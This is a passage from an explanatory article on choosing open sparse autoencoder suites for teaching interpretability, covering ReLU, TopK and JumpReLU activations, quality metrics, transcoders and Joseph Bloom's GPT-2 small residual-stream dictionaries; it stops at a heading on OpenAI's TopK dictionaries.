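# Choosing an open sparse autoencoder suite for teaching: GPT-2 small, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope

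## What a sparse autoencoder computes, and how ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU differ

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that takes the internal activations of a larger network and rewrites each as a sum of a few directions from a long list it learned in training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a trained network by the algorithms it runs, use SAEs because they can name many of these directions. One direction may correspond to a particular language, and another to the end of a particular phrase. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to language models at about the same time.

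A course can train one SAE itself. According to Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, a documentation page for the open-source library SAELens, a decent one takes hours to train on a single A100 GPU. A full set for a modern model takes far more compute. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) used over a fifth of GPT-3's training compute, so teachers mostly use SAEs that others have trained. A *suite* is a set of SAEs that one group has released together for one model or model family. The long-standing choices cover GPT-2 small (a 2019 model from OpenAI), Gemma 2 (Google) and Llama 3.1 8B (Meta). The suites differ in size, cost and access. They also differ in the activation function, one line of arithmetic inside the SAE that greatly affects what students see when they first open a dictionary.

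### Why single neurons are hard to read

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes one vector per token through a stack of layers. This vector is the *residual stream*, and in GPT-2 small it has 768 entries. Each layer adds to it twice, first from the attention block, which moves information between positions, and then from the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately. An *activation* here means the vector at one place in the network for one token. The open suites take activations from three places, or *sites*, which *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes as the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP block has added to it. Each SAE is made for one site in one layer. It is easy to feed it activations from the wrong layer by mistake, because the vector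 has the right length and the code still returns numbers.

The individual entries in the hidden layer of an MLP block, called neurons, are often hard to interpret because they are *polysemantic*, meaning that each responds to several unrelated kinds of input. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a single neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

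The individual entries of a residual stream vector are even harder to interpret. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the residual stream has no privileged basis. Multiplying its vectors by an invertible matrix, and undoing the multiplication in the weights that read them, would give the same model with completely different entries, so there is no reason to expect entry 412 to mean anything.

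Their explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. ("Feature" here means a concept or property that the network represents, not a unit of an SAE.) *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that once features outnumber neurons, the pigeonhole principle rules out a separate neuron for each. A space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. The overlap causes little interference as long as features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present on any one token, because features with overlapping directions then seldom occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are the natural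 candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions with less overlap.

Elhage and colleagues showed the effect by training a small network to embed five features, of varying importance, in two dimensions. With dense features, the network represented the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

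The interference that superposition causes is easy to compute for the pentagon. If the pentagon is regular, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the rest are 144 degrees apart. Suppose only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, and we measure every feature by the dot product of the activation with its direction. We get 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, and −0.81 for each of the other two. The negative values are easy to discard, but the two values of 0.31 are false positives. Much of the difference between ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU is in how they handle such false positives.

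It is less certain how far real language models work this way. Elhage and colleagues used synthetic data and tiny networks, and wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. In their toy example, a model has one on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires on A alone, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires on A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a lower loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. This argument depends on the next-token loss that language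 models train on. SAEs train on squared error instead, under which the two arrangements can have equal loss.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) write in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition is useful whether or not the hypothesis behind it holds everywhere. That seems the right attitude for a classroom too.

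### The encoder and the decoder

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be an activation with $n$ entries. An SAE computes

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first equation is the encoder. Each row of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$ works as a template: its dot product with $\mathbf{x}$, plus a bias, gives one number, the *pre-activation*. The activation function $\sigma$ then sets most of these numbers to zero. The second equation is the decoder, which takes what survives and adds up the matching columns of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$. Writing $\mathbf{d}_i$ for column $i$, the result is

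$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

Each of the $M$ hidden units is a *latent*. Lieberum and colleagues use this word to distinguish the learned unit from the feature it may or may not represent; older papers, and some newer ones, call both "features". $M$ is the *width* of the SAE, and $M/n$ is its *expansion factor*. Bricken and colleagues tried widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons, which gives expansion factors from 1 to 256. A trained SAE, viewed as a list of its directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, is a *dictionary*. An SAE's *L0* is the number of non-zero entries in $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$, averaged over tokens.

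Every latent can therefore be described in two ways, which He and colleagues call the encoder view and the decoder view. The encoder view describes which texts activate the latent and how strongly, and the decoder view describes the direction it contributes to the sum. The two need not match. Lieberum and colleagues initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each template starts out equal to its direction, but training can then change them separately. If students look for texts that activate a latent, they are testing its encoder, whereas if they *steer*, adding the latent's direction to the activations while the model writes, they are testing its decoder column. A latent can do well on the first exercise and badly on the second.

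Students who write the forward pass themselves are likely to get the bias wrong. Many SAEs subtract $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ from the activation before encoding it, so the encoder computes $\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$. Lieberum and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope SAEs this way, then folded the subtraction into the encoder bias, which becomes $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}} - \mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$. Anyone who loads these weights and subtracts $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ again gets wrong values without an error message. In SAELens, the `apply_b_dec_to_input` setting controls whether $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ is subtracted from the input.

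The encoder has to produce $M$ numbers from far fewer. This kind of projection can't be inverted in general, but recovery is often possible if the long vector is known to be sparse. Mathematicians have studied this problem for decades as compressed sensing, and there are stronger algorithms for it than one matrix multiplication. Bricken and colleagues chose an SAE instead, partly because it scales to billions of data points (they used 8 billion) and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features from the activations that the language model itself cannot access. An SAE, by contrast, has about the same power as one MLP block.

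### ReLU with an L1 penalty

The first SAEs for language models used the *rectified linear unit*, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which sets negative pre-activations to zero and passes the others through. On its own this doesn't give a sparse result. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, note that small positive values survive it, as the readings of 0.31 in the pentagon would. The training loss therefore contains a penalty:

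$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' values (their L1 norm) times a coefficient $\lambda$ that the trainer picks. Ideally, the loss would penalise the *number* of active latents, but that number changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the loss uses the sum instead.

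An autoencoder can lower its L1 penalty without activating fewer latents. Halving every latent's value and doubling every decoder column halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Trainers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each decoder column at 1.

The other trouble with the sum is harder to remove. A penalty on the sum falls on large, correct values as heavily as on small, spurious ones, and pulls all of them towards zero. Researchers call this *shrinkage*, and one latent is enough to show it. Suppose the true value is 1 and the SAE outputs $f$. The loss is $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

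$$f = 1 - \frac{\lambda}{2},$$

so with $\lambda = 1$ the SAE outputs a half, although it could have reconstructed the activation perfectly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use this example in the paper on Gated SAEs, and they also give a way to measure the effect in a trained dictionary, which would make a decent short exercise:

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{\mathbf{x}} \cdot \mathbf{x}]}.$$

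An SAE is unbiased if $\gamma = 1$ and shrinks its reconstructions if $\gamma < 1$. In the one-latent example, $\gamma = 0.25/0.5 = 0.5$. They found that $\gamma$ fell further below 1 as $\lambda$ increased.

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) checked for shrinkage in another way. They ran the encoder to find the active latents, then kept the decoder fixed and solved for the values of those latents that gave the best reconstruction. For ReLU SAEs, these values were on average larger than the encoder's. Scaling up the latents of a trained ReLU SAE corrects only part of the problem, because the penalty also affected which directions the SAE learned during training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of a ReLU SAE and trained only a rescaling and a shift, which recovered a small part of the improvement they got from a new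 architecture.

In the pentagon example, a ReLU SAE has two bad options. If its encoder takes plain dot products, three latents are active when only one feature is present, and the two extra ones make the reconstruction 1.19 times the right length. Lowering the encoder biases by 0.31 sets the extra latents to zero, but it also lowers the correct latent to 0.69. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes the same dilemma and gives it as the reason for wanting a threshold.

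### TopK

Gao and colleagues took the penalty out and put the sparsity into the activation function. TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token and zeroes the rest:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \text{TopK}(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2.$$

Their code also applies a ReLU, but this has little effect because the $k$ largest values are almost always positive. With no L1 term, nothing shrinks the surviving values, and when Gao and colleagues ran their check on TopK SAEs, the re-solved values were no larger on average than the original ones. TopK also lets the trainer choose L0 directly, whereas with a ReLU SAE one sets $\lambda$ and measures the resulting L0 after training.

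A drawback of TopK is that every token gets $k$ latents, whether it is a comma or a rare surname, which Gao and colleagues list as a limitation. Beginners will probably be more confused by the fact that whether a latent is active depends on all the others. A latent can have the same pre-activation on two tokens but be active only on the first, because at least $k$ other latents have higher pre-activations on the second.

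BatchTopK, a later variant, reduces the first problem by fixing the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens, so some tokens get more latents and others fewer. This would be awkward in use because a token's latents would depend on the other tokens in the batch. SAELens therefore replaces the ranking with thresholds when it saves BatchTopK SAEs, which makes them JumpReLU SAEs. He et al. made a similar conversion before releasing Llama Scope.

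### JumpReLU

JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold $\theta_i$ of its own. Below the threshold the output is zero, and above it the pre-activation passes through unchanged:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(z) = z\,H(z - \theta),$$

where $H$ is the step function, 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. In the pentagon, a threshold of 0.5 removes both readings of 0.31 and leaves the correct one at exactly 1. It isn't a complete cure. If feature 1 had strength 2, its neighbours would read 0.62 and get over the threshold.

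The loss now contains the count itself:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_0,$$

with $\lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_0$ for the number of active latents. An active latent costs $\lambda$ whatever its value, so shading the value downwards gains nothing. For the single latent from before, the choice is between $f = 0$, at a cost of 1, and $f = 1$, at a cost of $\lambda$. As long as $\lambda$ is below 1 the SAE does best to output the true value in full.

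What about the problem that a count gives gradient descent nothing to follow? It has not gone away. If a threshold moves from 0.50 to 0.51, then for nearly every token neither term of the loss changes at all. In the JumpReLU paper Rajamanoharan and colleagues get around this by looking at the *expected* loss over all tokens, which does change smoothly. Its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[\, 2\theta_i\, \mathbf{d}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}) \,\big|\, \pi_i(\mathbf{x}) = \theta_i \big] - \lambda \Big)\, p_i(\theta_i).$$

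Here $\pi_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the latent's pre-activation and $p_i$ is the density of its distribution, so $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how often a pre-activation lands very close to the threshold. The expectation inside the brackets is the extra reconstruction error from dropping these borderline cases, and $\lambda$ is the sparsity penalty that dropping them removes. Training raises the threshold if the penalty is larger than the error and lowers it if the error is larger. The code estimates the expectation and the density from the tokens in the batch whose pre-activations fall within a narrow window around $\theta_i$. The width of this window has to be tuned, since Lieberum and colleagues report that too narrow a window leaves the thresholds untrained and too wide a window reduces fidelity.

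The Gated SAE, which preceded JumpReLU by a few months, has one encoder path that selects which latents are active and another that sets their values. The penalty applies only to the first path. In the standard version, the two paths share their directions, which makes the encoder mathematically the same as a JumpReLU encoder, though the training loss differs.

### Two tokens by hand

In this example, an SAE has five latents, TopK uses $k = 2$, and the JumpReLU thresholds are 1.0, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The pre-activations are 3.1, 1.2, 0.9, 0.4 and −0.5 on the first token. On the second token, no latent stands out, and the pre-activations are 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

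| | First token | Active | Second token | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations | 3.1, 1.2, 0.9, 0.4, −0.5 | | 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | |
| ReLU | 3.1, 1.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0 | 4 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 5 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3.1, 1.2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| JumpReLU | 3.1, 0, 0.9, 0, 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Averaged over these two tokens, L0 is 4.5 for ReLU, 2 for TopK and 1 for JumpReLU. The comparison is slightly unfair because three separately trained SAEs would have learned different encoders and so produced different pre-activations. In particular, training would have lowered the ReLU SAE's biases to help remove values like 0.1.

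Some weak activations usually remain in a ReLU dictionary, and they are the first problem a student runs into. A latent's strongest examples look convincing, but further down the list the same latent is weakly active on unrelated text. Some of that activity may reflect a real secondary meaning, but much of it could be interference, and the dictionary provides no threshold for separating the two. A class working with ReLU dictionaries needs its own rule, such as ignoring activations below a tenth of the latent's maximum, and ideally the teacher announces it in advance.

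With TopK, the same number of latents is active on every token. On the second token above, students would be trying to interpret activations of 0.6 and 0.4, which were kept only because TopK had to keep two. On the first token, latent 3 is inactive despite a pre-activation of 0.9. If the pre-activation of latent 2 dropped from 1.2 to 0.7 and all the others stayed the same, latent 3 would become active at 0.9. A student might therefore reasonably, but wrongly, conclude from latent 3's inactivity that the token lacks the feature.

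Under JumpReLU, latent 3 is active in both versions because its value of 0.9 is above its threshold of 0.5, whatever the other latents' values are. Latent 2 is inactive at 1.2 because its threshold is 1.5, which shows that raw values are not comparable from one latent to the next. On the second token no latent is active, so the reconstruction is just $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$. This would be unusual in a real dictionary, which has many thousands of latents, but the number of active latents does vary from token to token. On a *feature dashboard*, a web page showing the texts that activate a latent most strongly and a histogram of its values, a JumpReLU latent has a gap between zero and its threshold, where a ReLU latent often has its tallest bars.

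BatchTopK with an average of 2 latents per token would keep the four largest values across the two tokens. These are 3.1, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. Any single threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 gives the same result without ranking the values, which is roughly how the conversion to JumpReLU works.

Decode Research now marks TopK, Gated and L1-penalized ReLU SAEs as legacy architectures and recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU for most purposes. It also calls the L1 version a good starting point for understanding SAEs. For teaching, that may matter more than the L1 version's legacy status, because shrinkage and weak false positives are easier to understand in a dictionary that has them.

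### Measures of quality

No single number says whether a dictionary is any good. The common ones come in groups, and the most widely reported group concerns the trade between sparsity and accuracy. L0 covers the first half. For accuracy there are two standard measures. The *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) is the squared error of the reconstruction, divided by the squared error of always guessing the average activation $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$:

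$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2}.$$

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than the constant guess. Gao and colleagues call the same quantity normalized MSE. Others report explained variance, which is 1 minus the FVU, though the denominator can differ between papers.

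FVU weights errors in all directions equally, but some directions affect the model's later layers more than others. An SAE might reproduce 90% of the variance and still miss a low-variance direction that the model relies on to predict the next token. *Delta loss* measures how much the model's predictions suffer from the SAE's errors. It is the increase in next-token cross-entropy loss on ordinary text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. A delta loss of 0.1 means that the model assigns the correct token about 10% less probability than before, taking the geometric mean over tokens.

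Some papers report *loss recovered* instead, which rescales delta loss so that replacing the activation with zeros scores 0% and a perfect reconstruction scores 100%. Gao and colleagues argue against using it for the residual stream, because zeros there damage the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Their largest SAE, with 16 million latents on GPT-4, scored 98.2%. Yet with that SAE spliced in, GPT-4's loss matched that of a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Students tend to read 98% as "nearly everything", and showing them both figures helps correct that.

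Sparsity (L0) and reconstruction error should be reported together, since either is easy to improve at the expense of the other. Even together they can mislead. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited width that uses one latent per token. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for each, but it would explain nothing. Reconstruction also becomes trivial as L0 approaches the dimension of the activation, and the latents stop being sparse in any useful sense. For GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, Gao and colleagues found that the quality of the latents got worse at $k = 512$.

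A second group of measures counts how often latents fire. A *dead* latent never or almost never activates. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens, and the JumpReLU paper uses a threshold of fewer than one activation in $10^7$ tokens. Dead latents take up memory and do nothing, so a dictionary's nominal width can overstate how many useful latents it has. Gao and colleagues cite an Anthropic dictionary in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive, and in their own experiments up to 90% of latents died without preventive measures. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead units to match inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and add a small loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. With these two changes, 7% of the latents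 in their largest SAE were dead.

Some latents fire on more than 10% of tokens, and these tend to be hard to interpret. TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries have more of them than Gated ones, but they are still rare. In the JumpReLU paper's dictionaries of width 131,072, they make up under 0.06% of latents, or fewer than 80. Because they fire so often, they appear in almost every sentence a student tries, so it helps if the teacher looks up which ones they are.

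Finally, people rate interpretability either by hand or automatically. By hand, raters look at texts on which a latent is active to different degrees, try to write an explanation, and mark the latent as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable. In the automated method, a language model usually writes the explanation from examples, then uses it to predict how strongly the latent will activate on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and true values. Explanations that are too broad can still score well. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation that covered every "stop" scored high. In the JumpReLU paper, an untrained, randomly initialised SAE scored much worse than trained ones but clearly above zero on average, so zero is the wrong baseline.

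Bricken and colleagues set out three conditions for a useful decomposition: (1) people can describe when a latent is active, (2) they can describe how changing it affects downstream layers, consistently with the first description, and (3) the latents together account for a good part of what the layer does. FVU and delta loss are relevant to the third condition, and interpretability scores to the first. None of the measures above tests the second, which students can check only by intervening on the model.

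### Transcoders and Matryoshka training

Two further designs turn up in the open suites. A *transcoder* has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE but a different target. It reads the input of an MLP block and tries to predict the block's *output*, where an SAE would give back the vector it was fed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruct}} = \lVert \text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2.$$

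He and colleagues describe a transcoder as a sparse approximation of the MLP block, meant for circuit analysis, which traces a computation from one latent to the next through the layers. An SAE on the MLP output can show that a latent is active after the block, but not which inputs activated it, because the block's own neurons, including polysemantic ones, lie in between. A transcoder replaces those neurons, so a student can follow a connection from the input through the latent's encoder row and out through its decoder column. Whatever the transcoder fails to predict is missing from the trace. Because a transcoder's input and output are different vectors, there is no reason for its encoder and decoder to resemble each other, so He and colleagues skip the transposed initialization they use for ordinary SAEs.

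*Matryoshka* training, named after the nested Russian dolls, changes the loss and leaves the forward pass alone. It addresses something that happens as dictionaries get wider. A latent for a general feature may give way to several for its special cases, which researchers call *feature splitting*. In a related fault, *feature absorption*, the general latent stays but goes silent on some of the cases it ought to cover, because a more specific latent has taken them over. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the activation several times, from the first part of its latents, then from a larger part, and finally from all of them:

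$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i \le m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i \Big\rVert_2^2.$$

In Decode Research's example, the widths in $\mathcal{M}$ are 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. The first 4,096 latents must also reconstruct the input without the others, so they tend to learn common, general features, while later latents can add detail. This makes the order of the latents informative, unlike in other SAEs. Earlier latents tend to be broader and activate more often, so a student looking for general concepts can start with them. Training takes longer because it computes a reconstruction at every width. Decode Research also warns against making the innermost level very narrow, since these SAEs are more prone than standard ones to *feature hedging*, where a latent blends several correlated features into one direction because there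 are too few latents to represent them separately.

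## The GPT-2 small dictionaries

Several groups have released dictionaries for GPT-2 small since late 2023, so "the GPT-2 small SAEs" in a tutorial could refer to any of half a dozen sets. Two of these sets matter most for a course. Joseph Bloom's residual-stream dictionaries from February 2024 use ReLU, and he publicly documented their training in unusual detail. OpenAI's dictionaries from June 2024 use TopK and cover more sites in each layer.

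### Twelve residual-stream dictionaries with ReLU

In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024), Joseph Bloom released one dictionary for each of the model's 12 layers. Each has 24,576 latents, 32 times the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. The dictionaries use ReLU with an L1 penalty. Bloom trained each one on 300 million tokens, in 128-token passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages.

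All twelve dictionaries take the residual stream at the start of a layer as input. On Neuronpedia, a website that hosts feature dashboards, the page for the first dictionary, *0-RES-JB*, lists its location as `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`. No attention block has run at that point and the vector holds only the embeddings, so a latent in the layer 0 dictionary can respond to a token and its position but not to the words around it. Students who want to see how latents respond to context will need a dictionary from a later layer.

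The table combines the quality figures from the post with the run times from *Jbloom's workspace*, the public log of the training runs.

| Layer | L0 | Variance explained | Live latents | Loss with reconstruction | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2 | 99.2% | 80.0% | 3.32 | 2 h 34 min |
| 1 | 14.7 | 98.4% | 83.4% | 3.33 | 3 h 6 min |
| 2 | 18.8 | 98.1% | 80.0% | 3.37 | 3 h 15 min |
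| 3 | 25.8 | 97.0% | 86.3% | 3.48 | 2 h 59 min |
| 4 | 33.1 | 95.8% | 97.7% | 3.44 | 2 h 27 min |
| 5 | 43.6 | 94.9% | 99.7% | 3.45 | 2 h 38 min |
| 6 | 49.7 | 93.9% | 100% | 3.44 | 2 h 41 min |
| 7 | 57.3 | 93.1% | 100% | 3.45 | 2 h 49 min |
| 8 | 65.5 | 92.6% | 100% | 3.45 | 2 h 59 min |
| 9 | 71.1 | 92.1% | 100% | 3.45 | 3 h 13 min |
| 10 | 53.8 | 91.1% | 100% | 3.52 | 3 h 39 min |
| 11 | 59.2 | 93.3% | 100% | 3.57 | 3 h 8 min |

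GPT-2 small's own loss is 3.3, so delta loss is about 0.02 in layer 0, about 0.15 in the middle layers and 0.27 in layer 11, where the correct token gets about 24% less probability. The post gives the model's loss to only one decimal place, so the delta losses for layers 0 and 1 are barely distinguishable from zero.

Bloom at first called these scores "pretty good". A commenter objected that 0.3 is roughly the gap between the Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Another replied that the texts and tokenizers differ, so the numbers aren't really comparable, though he guessed that something similar was true. Bloom then narrowed the claim to "pretty good as compared to our previous results". The table also covers only one dictionary at a time. Nobody in the discussion had measured the loss with several inserted at once, but the first commenter expected the errors to accumulate,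 perhaps faster than linearly.

How much this matters depends on the use. One side in that discussion held that if the reconstructions don't support the model's performance across ordinary text, there is little reason to trust that the latents are the variables the model computes with. On a narrow enough set of texts, almost any decomposition reconstructs well. The other side answered that explaining a narrow task, or monitoring a model for one behaviour, doesn't need a competitive loss. The second view seems fine for reading dashboards in class, but the first applies fully once students claim to have found the mechanism behind a behaviour.

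The post's summary gives the lowest L0 as 5, but its table gives it as 12.24, at layer 0. The 5 may come from the neighbouring L1 figure, 4.58, by mistake. A freshly loaded layer 0 dictionary should have an L0 of about 12.

L0 is nearly six times as high in layer 9 as at the input, but some of the rise may come from the training rather than from GPT-2 small itself. Bloom used the same L1 coefficient in every layer, and activations get longer in later layers. Georg Lang pointed out to him that the squared error grows with the square of that length and the L1 penalty only in proportion to it, so a fixed coefficient encourages sparsity less in later layers. This explanation is unsettled, because two commenters who looked at the loss found that it divides the squared error by a measure of the activations' size, which they described differently. Dividing by the variance would reverse Lang's effect,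 and dividing by its square root would cancel it.

The live-latent column shows that about 4,900 of the 24,576 latents in layer 0 are dead, and about as many in layer 2, so a student who picks a latent at random from either layer has a one-in-five chance of getting an empty dashboard. The table shows no dead latents from layer 6 on. *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, a companion report to the post, adds that latents active on a large share of tokens disappear after layer 5, and suggests that the later layers could have used wider dictionaries.

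Bloom gives a handful of examples of what the latents represent. A latent in layer 2 promotes the first names of presidents, and another responds to the letter "c" where the tokenizer has split it off the front of a word. Layer 5 has one for thanks and apologies and one for Star Wars, and layer 10 has one for violence and conflict. Bloom picked these examples, so they are little evidence of what the average latent represents. The dashboards behind them used about 3.1 million tokens, so a rare latent may have only a few weak examples.

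### Short prompts and weak activations

The loss figures hold only for passages of up to 128 tokens, the length Bloom used for evaluation. Beyond that, reconstruction gets worse quickly. A commenter who tried to reproduce the figures for layers 1 and 7 got much worse losses because he used passages of any length. Logan Riggs found the cause, and when the commenter limited passages to 128 tokens, he got Bloom's numbers.

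The same commenter's dictionaries for a small Pythia model, also trained on short passages, did not show this. The most likely explanation in the thread is that GPT-2 small learned a separate embedding for each position, whereas Pythia encodes positions by rotation, which carries over better to lengths an SAE was not trained on. Nobody in the thread ran an experiment to test this. For a class, keeping prompts under 128 tokens is enough.

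Another exchange in the comments bears on the weak activations that ReLU lets through. One researcher inserted a residual-stream SAE, kept only the $k$ strongest latents on each token, and tested the effect on an attention head that normally attends to "Mary" and not to "John". Keeping three latents per token was enough to preserve this pattern, but when he replaced "John" with "Martha", he had to keep more. Weaker latents may carry finer distinctions, such as the one between two women's names.

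Some evidence, however, supports ignoring weak activations. A second researcher, working with Neel Nanda on a circuit in a language model, compared two SAEs. The first had an L0 of 50, but they kept only its ten strongest latents on each prompt. The second had an L0 of 10 to begin with. The first did better on their task measure and was easier to interpret. A cut-off for weak activations is therefore reasonable when reading latents, but students who apply one while intervening on the model should check what it removes.

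### The ghost-gradient bug

The post credits part of its success to *ghost gradients*, a technique from Anthropic for reviving dead latents. A dead latent gets no gradient because its pre-activation is always negative, and ReLU is flat for negative inputs. Ghost gradients add a loss term that trains the dead latents to reconstruct what the rest of the SAE has missed. This term replaces ReLU with an exponential, which has a nonzero slope everywhere.

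The day after the post went up, Bloom added a note that his implementation was wrong. For a dead latent with pre-activation $z$, the code computed

$$e^{\text{ReLU}(z)} \quad\text{instead of}\quad e^{z}.$$

With $z = -2$, the correct version has a value and slope of 0.135, so training can change the encoder. The faulty version gives $e^0 = 1$ with a slope of zero. The extra term could still train the latent's decoder column, but not the encoder row that keeps the latent dead.

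After some ablation runs, Bloom reported in a second note that the dictionaries were still quite good. They had few dead latents in the later layers mainly because he had also halved the width, from about 50,000 latents to about 25,000, and narrower dictionaries have fewer dead latents. A correct implementation did reduce the number of dead latents, and he said he would add it to the library.

He edited only parts of the post, and other sentences in it still attribute the low number of dead latents to ghost gradients. The model card, jbloom's *GPT2-Small-SAEs*, also credits ghost gradients with reducing dead latents and doesn't mention the bug. Students who read either one without the notes at the top of the post will learn the wrong explanation.

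### What training one costs

Bloom says each of these dictionaries took about 3 hours to train. According to the log, the twelve runs took between 2 hours 27 minutes and 3 hours 39 minutes each, or about 35 hours in all. A week earlier, he had needed about 20 hours to train a dictionary with 50,000 latents on a billion tokens, including three rounds of *resampling*, in which the trainer resets dead latents and waits for the loss to recover. He estimated that run cost about $10 on an A6000, a workstation GPU. At the same hourly rate, a 3-hour run would cost about $1.50.

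The bug changes the explanation for the shorter training time. Going from a billion tokens to 300 million and halving the width cuts the work by a factor of 6.7, if time scales with both, which matches the drop from 20 hours to 3. The shorter run was therefore possible even though the ghost gradients mostly didn't work. Bloom also mentions gradually warming up the learning rate and initializing the decoder bias to the geometric median of the activations (a kind of average that outliers affect less). He had not tested the warm-up separately in these runs, so how much it helped is a guess.

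A student can train their own dictionary overnight and compare it with the released one for the same layer. The log in *Jbloom's workspace* records every setting, including the L1 coefficient of 0.00008, the peak learning rate of 0.0004, the batch size of 4,096 tokens and the random seed. The table above gives the L0, live fraction and loss to aim for. The student's results should be close but not identical, because the training library has changed since 2024.

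Comparing a second dictionary with the released one also shows which latents reappear when someone repeats the training. Bloom wanted to see many SAEs trained on the same model for this reason, and likened it to the way biologists sequence the same DNA many times.

### OpenAI's TopK dictionaries

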